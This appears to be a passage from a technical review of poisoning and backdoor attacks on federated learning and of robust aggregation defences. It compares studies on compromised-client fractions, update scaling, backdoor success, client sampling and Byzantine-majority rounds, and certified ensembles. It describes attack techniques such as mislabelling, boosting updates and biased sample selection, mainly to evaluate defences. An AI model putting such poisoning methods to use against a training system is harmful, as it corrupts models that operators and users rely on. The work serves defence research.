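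## What experiments at realistic fractions found

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their main experiments with 0.1% of clients compromised for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, the fractions they consider realistic. Their evidence that untargeted attacks do little harm at these fractions is good for norm bounding but much weaker for plain averaging, mainly because of how they measured accuracy.

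### The simulated federations

Companies don't release the data behind products such as Gboard, so Shejwalkar and colleagues split three public datasets among simulated clients:

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Cohort | Rounds | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 82.4% |
| CIFAR10 | Small images, 10 classes | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% |
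| Purchase | Shopping records, 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 81.2% |

FEMNIST contains the handwriting of 3,400 real people, and the team divided each person's images into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. The server used between 0.15% and 2.5% of the clients in each round, a much larger share than in a phone federation.

The data poisoners gave their training examples false labels, using one of two methods. One method reversed the order of the classes, so that the first of 62 became the last. In the other, the attacker trained a stand-in model and gave each example the label the model rated least likely. In the main tests, each compromised FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20.

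The model poisoners trained the shared model in reverse to increase its errors, then scaled the update to suit the aggregation rule. Against norm bounding, they knew the limit and sent updates of exactly that length. Against plain averaging, they multiplied the update by a number such as $10^{20}$.

### Losses under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues give two sets of figures for FEMNIST, one in the paper's introduction and one in its results section. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost:

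| Dataset | Where reported | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Introduction | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| FEMNIST | Results section | About 5 | About 2 |
| CIFAR10 | Introduction | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Purchase | Introduction | 0.1 | 9.0 |

They do not explain the difference. For data poisoning, the lower figure fits better with another of their tests, which varied the amount of mislabelled data. With up to 1% of FEMNIST clients compromised, they found a negligible effect even when each compromised client had 1,000 times as much data as an average client, or about 20,000 examples.

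No similar check exists for model poisoning, where the choice of figure matters more. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a loss of three to seven points significant for a production system. By that standard, a loss of nine or ten points is serious, but a loss of two is probably tolerable.

It is also unclear how they simulated a compromised fraction of 0.01%. That is about three clients in a federation of 34,000, half a client in the Purchase federation and a tenth of a client in the CIFAR10 one. Their appendix lists the number of clients, the cohort size and the number of rounds, but not how they handled fractions of a client. They may have treated each place in a cohort as compromised with a probability of 0.01%, which would give an average of 2.5 compromised appearances in the CIFAR10 run. If they instead rounded up to one whole client, the fraction was 0.1% and the average was 25 appearances.

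### Why the highest accuracy is a misleading measure

Shejwalkar and colleagues define the impact of an attack as

$$I = \max_t A_t - \max_t A^*_t$$

where $A_t$ is the model's accuracy after round t without an attack and $A^*_t$ is its accuracy after round t with one. Each maximum is the highest accuracy in any round, not the accuracy at the end.

This matters a great deal for model poisoning under plain averaging, because one selected compromised client is enough to stop all further learning. The highest accuracy in an attacked run is then whatever the model had reached before such a client was first selected. The reported loss of accuracy reflects how far training had got by that point and is almost no guide to the quality of the final model.

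The arithmetic suggests that most of these runs ended badly. The FEMNIST and CIFAR10 runs each filled 25,000 places (50 × 500 and 25 × 1,000). If 0.01% of the places went to compromised clients, the chance of at least one appearance was

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{25{,}000} \approx 92\%$$

For Purchase, with 12,500 client selections, the chance of selecting a compromised client at least once was 71%. If selecting one once does the damage that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, about nine in ten of the FEMNIST and CIFAR10 runs would have ended with a useless model, even though the highest accuracy fell by only a few points.

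The timing of the first appearance could also explain why the two FEMNIST figures differ. Half of such runs would have their first appearance by round 139, and the rest later or not at all. The ten-point loss may come from a run that the attacker stopped early, and the two-point loss from one that the attacker stopped late. This is a guess, but with so few appearances per run, one or two runs could easily produce very different results.

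The measure does make sense for an operator who can roll the model back after a bad round. With a cohort of 50, only about 0.5% of rounds would contain a compromised client, so rollback would hardly slow training. The experiments therefore support plain averaging combined with testing and rollback, but they don't show that plain averaging is safe alone. They also leave open Cao and Gong's objection about late selection, because a model that an attacker ruins in the final round would score almost the same as one that was never attacked.

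Data poisoning works gradually, so the highest accuracy probably hides less of its effect, though it could still hide a decline towards the end. In the FEMNIST runs, the honest clients' learning rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its starting value by round 500, so they would have repaired late damage slowly.

Larger cohorts make plain averaging more vulnerable. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients in a round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a cohort of that size includes at least one of them in 39% of rounds, compared with 0.5% for the cohort of 50 they simulated. The first would appear in the second or third round on average. Each client would have only a hundredth of the weight it had in the simulation, but that hardly matters if the attacker multiplies the update by $10^{20}$. Without a limit on updates, training would fail almost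 immediately, and the operator would have to discard about two rounds in five.

### Losses under norm bounding and two robust rules

Attacks reduce accuracy much less when the server limits each update's influence on the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. At the fractions of compromised clients they considered realistic, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets.

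This result was almost guaranteed for norm bounding at 0.01%. Over 500 rounds with η = 1, an attacker with that fraction of clients can move the model by at most TqηS = 0.05S, a twentieth of one full-length update.

Their test with 1% of clients compromised, a hundred times their ceiling for model poisoning, is more informative. It allowed a total push of 5S over 500 rounds and 10S over 1,000, yet attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Because the maximum total push does not depend on cohort size, this result should carry over to large cohorts much better than the result for plain averaging. They also compared cohort sizes under norm bounding and found no noticeable effect, which supports this.

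They also ran a test of 5,000 rounds to see whether a slow attack would eventually succeed. With 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and the model's accuracy kept rising. With norm bounding, the model lost less than five points of accuracy. An attacker with 0.01% of clients would need 50,000 rounds to push the model as far, which is many times longer than any Gboard run described so far. The danger seems greater for an operator who keeps training the same model for years.

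The comparison between the three defences is somewhat unfair to norm bounding, because the other two use the number of compromised clients in the round. The trimmed mean, as Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, discards that many of the highest and lowest values, and Multi-Krum also uses the number. A real server does not know it and would have to guess. At realistic fractions the number is zero in most rounds, and a trimmed mean that discards nothing is the same as plain averaging.

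Even so, norm bounding did about as well as the other defences. With 10% of clients compromised, attacks on FEMNIST did more damage under the trimmed mean than under norm bounding, and on CIFAR10 the damage was almost equal. This is good evidence that defences that need little computation are enough against untargeted attacks in a large federation.

Limiting how much data each client can use seems to protect against data poisoning. When Shejwalkar and colleagues capped a compromised client's data at 100 times the average, the attacks had negligible effect under the robust rules and norm bounding. Under plain averaging, the effect depended on the dataset. The attack that relied on a stand-in model was also weaker when the attacker did not know the real model's design, which is normal for an attacker who controls only the data.

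### Data poisoning across institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated a cross-silo federation of 50 institutions, all of which took part in every round. They assumed that the attacker could not break into an institution but could get some of its customers or patients to supply false records. The institutions trained on all the records without inspecting them, which favours the attacker.

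In their example, 50 institutions have up to 50 users each, and 50 users in total are compromised. The attacker could place one compromised user in each institution, or put all 50 in a single institution and corrupt everything it held. Neither arrangement had much effect in their tests, even under plain averaging. When the compromised users were concentrated, the honest institutions outweighed the corrupted ones, and when they were spread out, honest users outweighed them within each institution.

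The researchers did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider a break-in too unlikely. Under plain averaging, though, one compromised institution could ruin the model in the first round.

### Backdoors when fewer than 1% of clients are malicious

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each with roughly 100 images. The server used 30 clients per round, or about 0.9% of the total. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens as ones, but only in certain people's handwriting. The main test targeted 30 people, who had written about 300 sevens between them.

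Sun and colleagues compared an attacker controlling 3.3% of the clients (about 112 people) with one controlling 0.33% (about 11). The larger attacker did much better, both with unlimited updates and with updates limited to a length of 10. They concluded that success declines once the attacker has less than 1% of the clients, but the threshold is uncertain because the two fractions are a factor of ten apart. Even 0.33% is 33 times the ceiling for model poisoning, so the results are encouraging for deployments where attackers stay below that ceiling. However, Neves's attacker later succeeded with 0.1% of clients in cohorts of ten.

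Sun and colleagues also tested backdoors that targeted the handwriting of 10, 20, 30 and 50 people. Attacks became harder as the number of people grew, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients held more examples that contradicted them.

The norm-bounding experiments had one attacker in every round and limited the length of each update to 3, 5 or 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so even the strictest limit left nearly all of them unchanged. A limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding a small amount of random noise made it considerably more effective.

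An operator would therefore have to choose the limit carefully. Sun and colleagues give no general method for choosing it, and the right value probably changes as training progresses and updates from honest clients shrink.

### Backdoors under more practical conditions

In 2026, Chen and colleagues re-examined how attacks perform outside the usual idealised experiments. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, with ten clients taking part in each round. The server used plain averaging with no defence. The six datasets covered images, text and tables of records, a much wider range than in most earlier work.

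The experiments compared an ideal condition with a practical one. In the ideal condition, clients normally had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical condition, the data differed between clients, slower devices trained for less time, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver an update.

Several backdoors worked almost perfectly under ideal conditions but became much less reliable under practical ones. On hospital records, one attack based on unusual inputs remained effective, while three others had little success. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one fraction of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same fraction, so an operator would probably have noticed. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Several attacks still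 did well on CIFAR10, film reviews and news articles.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to random client selection, but their experiment does not measure how much it contributes. By their definitions, the two conditions differ only in data, devices and connections, and both seem to have used the same random selection. The results do show that variety among clients makes backdoors less predictable.

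Chen and colleagues tested attackers that were stronger than realistic ones in one way and weaker in another. With 100 clients, the smallest possible attacker controls 1% of them, a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning. That one client would take part in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds of an image run, usually with around a tenth of the weight. But Chen and colleagues did not let attackers boost their updates, arguing that boosting damages ordinary accuracy and so reveals the attack. Model replacement gets most of its power from boosting, so its poor results on some datasets are not surprising. A real attacker might well boost updates anyway, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues did so without reducing accuracy on the main task.

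The study's best contribution is its measure of success. Chen and colleagues average the backdoor's success over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much it varies. For untargeted attacks, they propose measuring the loss of accuracy over the same period. If Shejwalkar and colleagues had used this measure for model poisoning under plain averaging, the model would probably have been ruined before the last tenth began in about 90% of their FEMNIST runs. Chen and colleagues also implemented a range of untargeted attacks but left the results out of the paper, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2021 findings.

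### An attack that claims to work in production

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an untargeted attack that needs no false labels. The attacker changes which of a compromised client's own examples are used for training, favouring those on which a stand-in model has the highest error. The client's error on these examples falls, so its training appears to go well, but the shared model gets worse at everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Because the updates come from real training on correctly labelled data, robust aggregation rules have difficulty detecting them.

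Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. The simpler one builds a pool of the hardest examples and draws training batches from it. The other learns by trial and error which level of difficulty does the most damage. They simulated 100 clients for 250 rounds, sampling ten clients per round and compromising 10% of all clients. On CIFAR10, the second version reduced a small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 39.8% under plain averaging, a loss of 19.3 points. Ordinary label flipping reduced accuracy by only 1.9 points.

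The attack also worked against several defences. It lowered accuracy by 10.1 points under the trimmed mean, 9.1 under Krum and 9.0 under FLTrust, in which the server trains on its own small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that resemble the update it gets. When clients held different kinds of data, the attack still lowered accuracy by between 11 and 16 points under plain averaging. Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured the highest accuracy in each run, but here that makes the result more impressive, because the loss cannot be a brief dip if the model never reached its normal accuracy.

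The claim that this is a production setting is much less convincing. Liu and colleagues present their list of practical settings as following Shejwalkar and colleagues, but it allows data poisoning by up to 10% of clients, where the original allows 0.1%. The attack also seems to belong under model poisoning, which the original limits to 0.01% of clients. The attacker leaves the data unchanged but has to alter the software that selects training examples, which by the usual definition requires a model poisoner's access. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their attacker up to a thousand times as many clients as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

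Their own results suggest that the damage depends heavily on the share of clients compromised. The model lost 19.3 points with 10% of clients compromised and 8.6 points with 5%. If the loss kept falling at least in proportion, an attacker with 0.1% of clients would cause a loss of less than 0.2 points. That is a long extrapolation from two results, but neither suggests that the attack stays strong when only a few clients are compromised.

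However, a supplier might be able to reach 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the altered sampling code could enter the system during development or maintenance. The attack is more worrying when it comes from a supplier than from a botnet.

### Attackers who take part in every round

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, far more of each than any of these studies. They used two image datasets, two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. But every client took part in every round, so the tests leave out the protection that client sampling can give.

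They criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues for using only small numbers of malicious clients, which leaves larger groups unexplored. Their benchmark is most useful for seeing what the defences do when malicious clients are always present. These are some of the averages across attacks, training methods and ways of dividing the data:

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, digits | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR10 | Success of targeted attacks, digits |
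|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

Norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum against untargeted model poisoning, as Shejwalkar and colleagues also found, but it did much worse than FLTrust, particularly on digits. When attackers are always present, a better defence can apparently gain a lot of accuracy over a simple one. At realistic fractions of compromised clients, norm bounding lost at most a point of accuracy, so a more elaborate defence could improve little on it.

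The last column is more worrying because norm bounding reduced the success of targeted attacks by only about one percentage point compared with plain averaging. Sun and colleagues found that norm bounding worked well with one attacker in a cohort of 30 and a carefully chosen limit. The two results may be compatible, and they suggest that the protection depends on the attacker's share of the round and on the limit.

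Zhang and colleagues also found that model poisoning usually did more damage when clients had different kinds of data, because honest updates then vary more and malicious ones are harder to distinguish. Chen and colleagues found that this variety made many backdoors less reliable. The two findings concern different attacks, and the 2025 benchmark found no clear trend for targeted attacks. Phones hold very different data, but an operator can't safely rely on that variety as a defence.

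### Large cohorts with few compromised clients

Some researchers have used larger federations, but usually with a large malicious fraction as well. In one part of their work on uncoordinated attacks, Mouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, with 100 clients per round. Their attack usually did more damage than older ones. They suggested that some results differed from their smaller tests because certain rounds contained few attackers or none. However, a round would contain 20 attackers on average and nearly always between 12 and 28. The chance of a round with none is about one in five billion, so rounds without attackers cannot explain the difference.

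The next table compares the conditions in these experiments with Gboard's published cohort size:

| Experiment | Type of attack | Clients | Cohort | Share compromised | Average compromised clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Untargeted | 1,000 to 34,000 | 25 to 50 | 0.01% to 10% | 0.0025 to 5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Backdoor | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% to 3.3% | 0.1 to 1 |
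| Chen and colleagues | Backdoor | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% | 0.1 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Untargeted | 100 | 10 | 5% to 10% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Mouri and colleagues | Untargeted | 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Gboard at the 0.01% ceiling (no experiment) | Either | 0.8 to 16.6 million | 6,500 | 0.01% | 0.65 |

Most of the studies that vary the malicious fraction found that a smaller one does less harm, although Chen and colleagues found exceptions. Only Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks at 0.1% or below. No study in the table tested the combination that Gboard would face, in which compromised clients appear in about half of all rounds but each has less than a six-thousandth of the weight.

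The amount of computation required is probably a large part of the reason. A FEMNIST run requires 25,000 client training sessions with 50 clients per round, and would require 2.5 million with 5,000 clients per round. The federation would also need at least 10,000 clients for 0.01% of them to equal one client.

The missing experiment may not matter much for untargeted attacks under norm bounding, because the 1% tests let the attacker push the model much further than a realistic attacker could with any cohort size. It matters more for backdoors, which no study in the table tested below 0.33%.

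All of these experiments also select clients at random, without making the attacker's devices available more often than others. With the advantage that LinkedIn's figures suggest, 0.01% of the clients would be selected as often as 0.045% would be without it. Norm bounding would still have a wide margin against untargeted attacks, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found small losses at 1%, but plain averaging would not. With a cohort of 5,000, the share of rounds containing a compromised client would rise from 39% to about 90%, and an operator who relied on rollback would have to discard nearly all rounds.

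## How sampling affects defences that need an honest majority

Client sampling keeps compromised clients out of many rounds, which helps the operator under plain averaging. But it can help the attacker when the operator uses the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. These rules work only while malicious clients are a small enough minority of the cohort, and a random cohort sometimes contains a far larger share of them than the population does.

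In the earlier example with five clients, one attacker sent −100 and the median was still 1.0. If the server instead happens to draw three attackers, who all send −100, and two honest clients, who send 0.8 and 1.0, the median is −100. The trimmed mean, after discarding one value from each end, is −66.4. Norm bounding with a limit of 1.5 gives −0.54, which is also in the wrong direction but much closer to the honest values.

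Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, so a round in which attackers control more than half of the cohort is a Byzantine-majority round.

### How the risk builds up over a training run

Suppose the attacker controls 20% of a large population and the server draws ten clients per round. The average cohort contains two malicious clients. The chance of six or more is

$$P = \sum_{x=6}^{10}\binom{10}{x}\,0.2^x\,0.8^{10-x} \approx 0.64\%$$

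(This is the binomial approximation to the hypergeometric model.) A risk of one in 157 might be acceptable if the operator took it once. But the server draws a new cohort every round, and the chance of at least one Byzantine-majority round in T rounds is

$$1-(1-P)^T$$

With 500 rounds, that is 96%. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) warn in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that a single such round can destroy the whole training run.

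A rule that needs a strict honest majority loses its guarantee when at least five of the ten sampled clients are malicious, which happens in 3.3% of rounds. Krum's guarantee requires at most three malicious clients in a cohort of ten, and 12% of rounds exceed that.

Maric and Abbas point out that a round that breaks the guarantee does not necessarily ruin the model, because the harm also depends on what the attackers send and how much the honest updates differ. They simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, with an aggregation rule that could tolerate less than a third. When each client took part 2% of the time, for an average of four clients per round, more than 21% of rounds reached that limit. In a similar simulation with about six clients per round, the model got worse but did not collapse. The median's error settled at roughly 0.01, compared with less than 0.001 when about 60 clients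 took part.

A smaller cohort isn't always riskier. With the same 15% of clients malicious and the same limit, a cohort of one reaches the limit 15% of the time, a cohort of three 39%, and a cohort of four 11%. The risk falls between three and four because it then takes two malicious clients to reach the limit instead of one. Larger cohorts are still generally safer, because the malicious share varies less from round to round as the cohort grows.

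### How large the cohort has to be

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server must sample to keep this risk small over a whole run. Let f be the number of malicious clients that the operator sets the rule to tolerate in each cohort, and ε the acceptable chance that any round exceeds it. Their condition is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(T/\varepsilon)}{D(f/n,\;q)}$$

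where

$$D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how surprising a malicious share of a would be in a sample from a population where the share is b. The chance that the malicious share exceeds f in one round is at most $e^{-nD}$, so the chance that it does so in any of T rounds is at most $Te^{-nD}$. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for n gives the condition. If the resulting n is larger than the number of clients in the federation, the server uses every client.

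The condition is awkward to use because n appears on both sides and the operator also has to choose f. Allouah and colleagues therefore give a threshold above which a suitable f always exists:

$$n_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\;q)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(1/2,\;q) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}$$

With 15 malicious clients out of 150, q is 10% and D is about 0.51. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the logarithm in the numerator is 12.2. Dividing that by D gives 23.9, which rounds up to 24. Adding two gives a cohort of 26.

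The threshold does not depend on the total number of clients, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, going from 500 rounds to 2,000 raises the required cohort from 57 to 63. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the formula is optimal up to a constant factor, so a cohort smaller by more than that factor would fail more often than the operator allowed.

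An experiment tested the idea on part of the FEMNIST handwriting data, with 150 clients and 500 rounds. The server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, then took a trimmed mean. When 30 clients were malicious, training failed if the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57 in this case, about twice the number needed in the experiment.

The failures may have stopped near 30 clients per round because a cohort of that size is unlikely to be at least half malicious. If the server draws 30 of these 150 clients each round, the chance of this happening in at least one of the 500 rounds is about 1.3%. If it draws 20, the chance is 43%. The formula gives a larger cohort size partly because it ignores how small the population is. With only 150 clients, drawing one malicious client noticeably reduces the number of malicious clients left to draw.

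In tests with 15 malicious clients, Allouah and colleagues used the thresholds directly, so the server sampled 26 clients in each of 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 in each of 1,500 rounds on CIFAR10.

A cohort above the threshold prevents attackers from taking control, but they can still do some harm. In theory, an error proportional to f/n remains no matter how many rounds are run. With 20% of clients malicious, the rule has to tolerate attackers making up almost half of a cohort of 57, but only about 35% of a cohort of 186, which is closer to their true share. Allouah and colleagues show that the benefit of adding more clients levels off at around that size. For a federation of 1,000 clients, sampling about a fifth of them is therefore nearly as good as using them all.

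### When sampling protects and when it harms

This seems to contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that sampling makes federated learning harder to attack. Both findings follow from the same probabilities, and they differ because of the share of clients that the attacker controls:

| Malicious share of all clients | Byzantine-majority rounds, cohort of 10 | At least one in 500 rounds | Cohort required for 500 rounds at 99% confidence |
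|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Practically never | Practically never | 6 |
| 1% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 10% | 0.015% | 7% | 26 |
| 20% | 0.64% | 96% | 57 |
| 40% | 17% | Practically certain | 601 |

If the attacker controls 0.01% of clients, the ceiling for model poisoning, the chance of a Byzantine majority in a cohort of ten is about 2 in 10 sextillion. Even if constant availability and a badly designed selection scheme raised the attacker's share to 2%, the formula would require a cohort of only 12 clients, far fewer than Gboard's minimum.

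A larger cohort makes harmful rounds more common under plain averaging but rarer under the median, because attackers need about half of the cohort to control the median. In a cohort of 6,500 phones, they would need to have compromised 3,251 for a majority. An operator who replaces plain averaging with the median therefore has a good reason to enlarge the cohort.

Byzantine-majority rounds are a serious problem mainly when a few dozen or a few hundred clients take part intermittently and an attacker might control at least a tenth of them. Many laboratory simulations have these conditions. In the *BadSampler* experiments, which used cohorts of ten with 10% of clients malicious, the chance that at least one round exceeded Krum's limit was about 87%. Robust rules may perform poorly in such simulations partly because the cohorts are so small.

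The problem does not occur in a cross-silo federation where every institution takes part in every round, because the malicious share of the cohort never changes. It still occurs if only some of the institutions take part in each round.

### Clipping how much the gradient changes

The simplest remedy is to sample more clients, but in a small federation this can mean using almost all of them. For 150 clients with 30 malicious, the formula gives a sample of 57, which is 38% of the federation. Malinovsky and colleagues instead limit what a malicious majority can do, so the server can keep using small cohorts.

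Their method works with gradients. A client's gradient shows how its error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and training moves the model in the direction that reduces the error. The server keeps a running estimate of the average honest gradient and proceeds as follows:

1. It moves the model a short step, using the current estimate.
2. It draws a small cohort. Each client works out how much its own gradient changed between the old model and the new one, using a small batch of its data, and sends that difference.
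3. The server clips each difference to a length proportional to the distance the model just moved.
4. It combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.
5. Occasionally, at random, it draws a larger cohort instead. These clients send complete gradients calculated from all their data, and the server uses a robust rule to build a new estimate.

The clipping limit is

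$$\lambda_{t+1} = a\,\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert$$

where a is a constant that the operator chooses. If the model has moved only a little, an honest client's gradient should have changed only a little, so a suitable limit affects honest clients much less than attackers. A cohort made up entirely of attackers can still shift the estimate, but only by a small amount. Ordinary norm bounding also caps the harm from a malicious majority, but a fixed limit allows equally large pushes throughout training. Here the limit shrinks as the model settles.

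In one test, Malinovsky and colleagues trained a simple classifier with 15 honest clients and five attackers, all holding the same data. The server sampled four clients per round. The attackers behaved honestly unless they had a majority of the sample, and then they tried to pull the model back to its starting point. This would have happened in only about 3% of rounds, yet the model stayed near its starting point until clipping was added, which let it reach the correct solution. An operator who judged clients by their usual behaviour would have had trouble spotting these attackers.

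The method needs little extra memory on the server, because the running estimate is one vector as long as the model, however many clients there are. The occasional large cohorts are more demanding, because they must be big enough that attackers remain a minority even if the server selects every attacker. With 1,000 compromised phones in a federation of ten million, a cohort of slightly more than 2,000 clients would be enough, which is well within Gboard's usual range. If 20% of the ten million were malicious, the cohort would need more than four million clients.

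Allouah and colleagues object that the guarantee weakens when the large rounds are rare. The error bound is divided by the fraction of rounds that are large, so if one round in 100 is large, the bound is 100 times what it would be if every round were. Complete gradients also take a lot of computation for a client with a lot of data, such as a hospital, though less for a phone with a few hundred examples.

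The technique behind the proof works poorly for neural networks, so Malinovsky and colleagues offer a simpler version for them. The server compares each client's contribution with the combined result from the previous round, clips the difference, and then applies a robust rule. On handwritten digits, with five malicious clients out of 20, neither robust rule they tested could withstand the pull-back attack without clipping. Against the other attacks, the rules did about as well or better with clipping as without it. Most operators would need this simpler version, but the researchers have no proof that it works.

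### Reusing stored momentum

A server can also avoid a malicious majority by including past contributions from clients that are absent from the round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) proposes DeMoA, a method in which the server stores every client's last contribution. Each contribution is a momentum vector, a running combination of that client's recent gradients. Momentum smooths out random variation, which makes it easier to notice attackers who push the model slightly in the same direction every round.

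If each client takes part with probability p, a round works like this:

1. The server selects clients at random and sends them the model.
2. Each selected client calculates a new gradient, adds it to its momentum and sends the result.
3. The server shrinks the stored momentum of every client that it did not select, because old information is less reliable.
4. It applies a robust rule to all the vectors, new and stored, and updates the model.

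For client i with momentum $v_i$ and new gradient $g_i$, the update is

$$v_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha p)\,v_i + \begin{cases}\alpha\,g_i & \text{if the server selected client } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where α controls how much weight new gradients get. With α = 0.9 and p = 10%, an absent client's momentum shrinks by 9% each round and is down to 39% of its original size after ten rounds.

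If five of 25 clients are malicious, the robust rule always receives 25 vectors, five of them from attackers, even in a round where the server selects only attackers.

Otsuka and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR10, with 20% of clients malicious and 10% taking part in an average round. That means two or three clients per round, and malicious ones would outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Two standard methods collapsed in the first pass through the data, despite using a robust rule. DeMoA reached the highest accuracy in most settings, but it did badly with some robust rules, and Otsuka and colleagues have not yet tested attacks designed to exploit the stored vectors. The neural-network version of Malinovsky and colleagues' method was generally stable but less accurate, and it sometimes failed when clients held different kinds of data.

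Their proof also covers a much smaller malicious share than their experiments. In their simplified example with 10% participation, the proof holds only if the malicious share is below about 0.19%, roughly a hundredth of the 20% they tested. Proofs like this often set stricter limits than necessary, so the method may well work with much larger shares, but the evidence for that is experimental. With a share below 0.19%, rounds with a Byzantine majority would be extremely rare in cohorts of ordinary size, so the operator would have little need for the method.

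DeMoA sends no extra data between the server and the clients, but the server must store a vector for each client with as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, that is 4 megabytes per client, or 100 megabytes for 25 clients and 40 terabytes for ten million phones. The robust rule has to process all of this data in every round.

Besides storage, infrequent selection is an obstacle on phones. With a cohort of 1,000 out of ten million, a phone would wait 10,000 rounds on average between selections, which is longer than most training runs, so nearly all the stored vectors would be empty or badly out of date. The proof avoids empty vectors by having every client take part in the first round, which is unrealistic for a phone federation. The server would also have to recognise returning phones and see their individual contributions, which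 conflicts with anonymous participation and secure aggregation. DeMoA is better suited to a federation of dozens or hundreds of known clients, where Byzantine-majority rounds are also most likely.

Otsuka and colleagues criticise Allouah and colleagues for requiring too many clients per round. The criticism is fair for small federations, but the requirement is a fixed number of clients rather than a percentage of the federation. In a federation of ten million clients, 20% of them malicious, 57 clients per round would meet it, which is less than 0.001% of the total.

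### Using random groups to guarantee predictions

Sampling can also provide a guarantee about the finished model's predictions. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train many separate models, each on a small random group of clients, and take a majority vote of their predictions. The groups are small enough that most contain no malicious client, so most of the models are clean and can outvote the rest.

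With N clients, m of them malicious, and groups of k, the chance that a group is clean is

$$\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If ten clients are drawn at random from 1,000, of whom 20 are malicious, the chance that the group contains no malicious clients is about 82%. When each group trains its own model, malicious clients can therefore affect about 18% of the models.

In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the correct label to the runner-up. Each switch cuts the correct label's lead by two votes, so the lead shrinks by twice the affected share, or about 37 percentage points. Suppose that without an attack 90% of the models would classify an image as a seven and 5% as a one. The worst possible attack would leave the votes at about 72% to 23%, and the prediction would still be a seven. No attack by those 20 clients can change that prediction, even with a new type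 of backdoor.

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly with such a guarantee. On handwritten digits, with 500 models and groups of ten clients, Cao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 88% when 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

The guarantee disappears quickly as the attacker gains clients. With 61 malicious clients, only about 53% of groups are clean, and certified accuracy is zero. A slight majority of clean groups is not enough, because the server trains only 500 of the many possible groups and must allow for sampling error. Larger groups produce more accurate models but are less likely to be clean.

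*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version in which each client belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns the group by applying a fixed formula to the client's user ID. Each malicious client can then affect only one model, so a prediction is safe from m malicious clients if the correct label leads by more than 2m votes. With 500 groups and 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, certified accuracy on digits was 81%. It was at most 74% when clients held more varied data.

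Training a model for each group takes less work than it may seem, because each client helps train only the models of the groups it belongs to. In the 2021 experiment, clients belonged to an average of five of the 500 groups. In the version where groups don't overlap, each client helps train only one model, and small groups finish in fewer rounds. In one test, each client did no more work than it would have done for a single shared model, and certified accuracy was still 73%.

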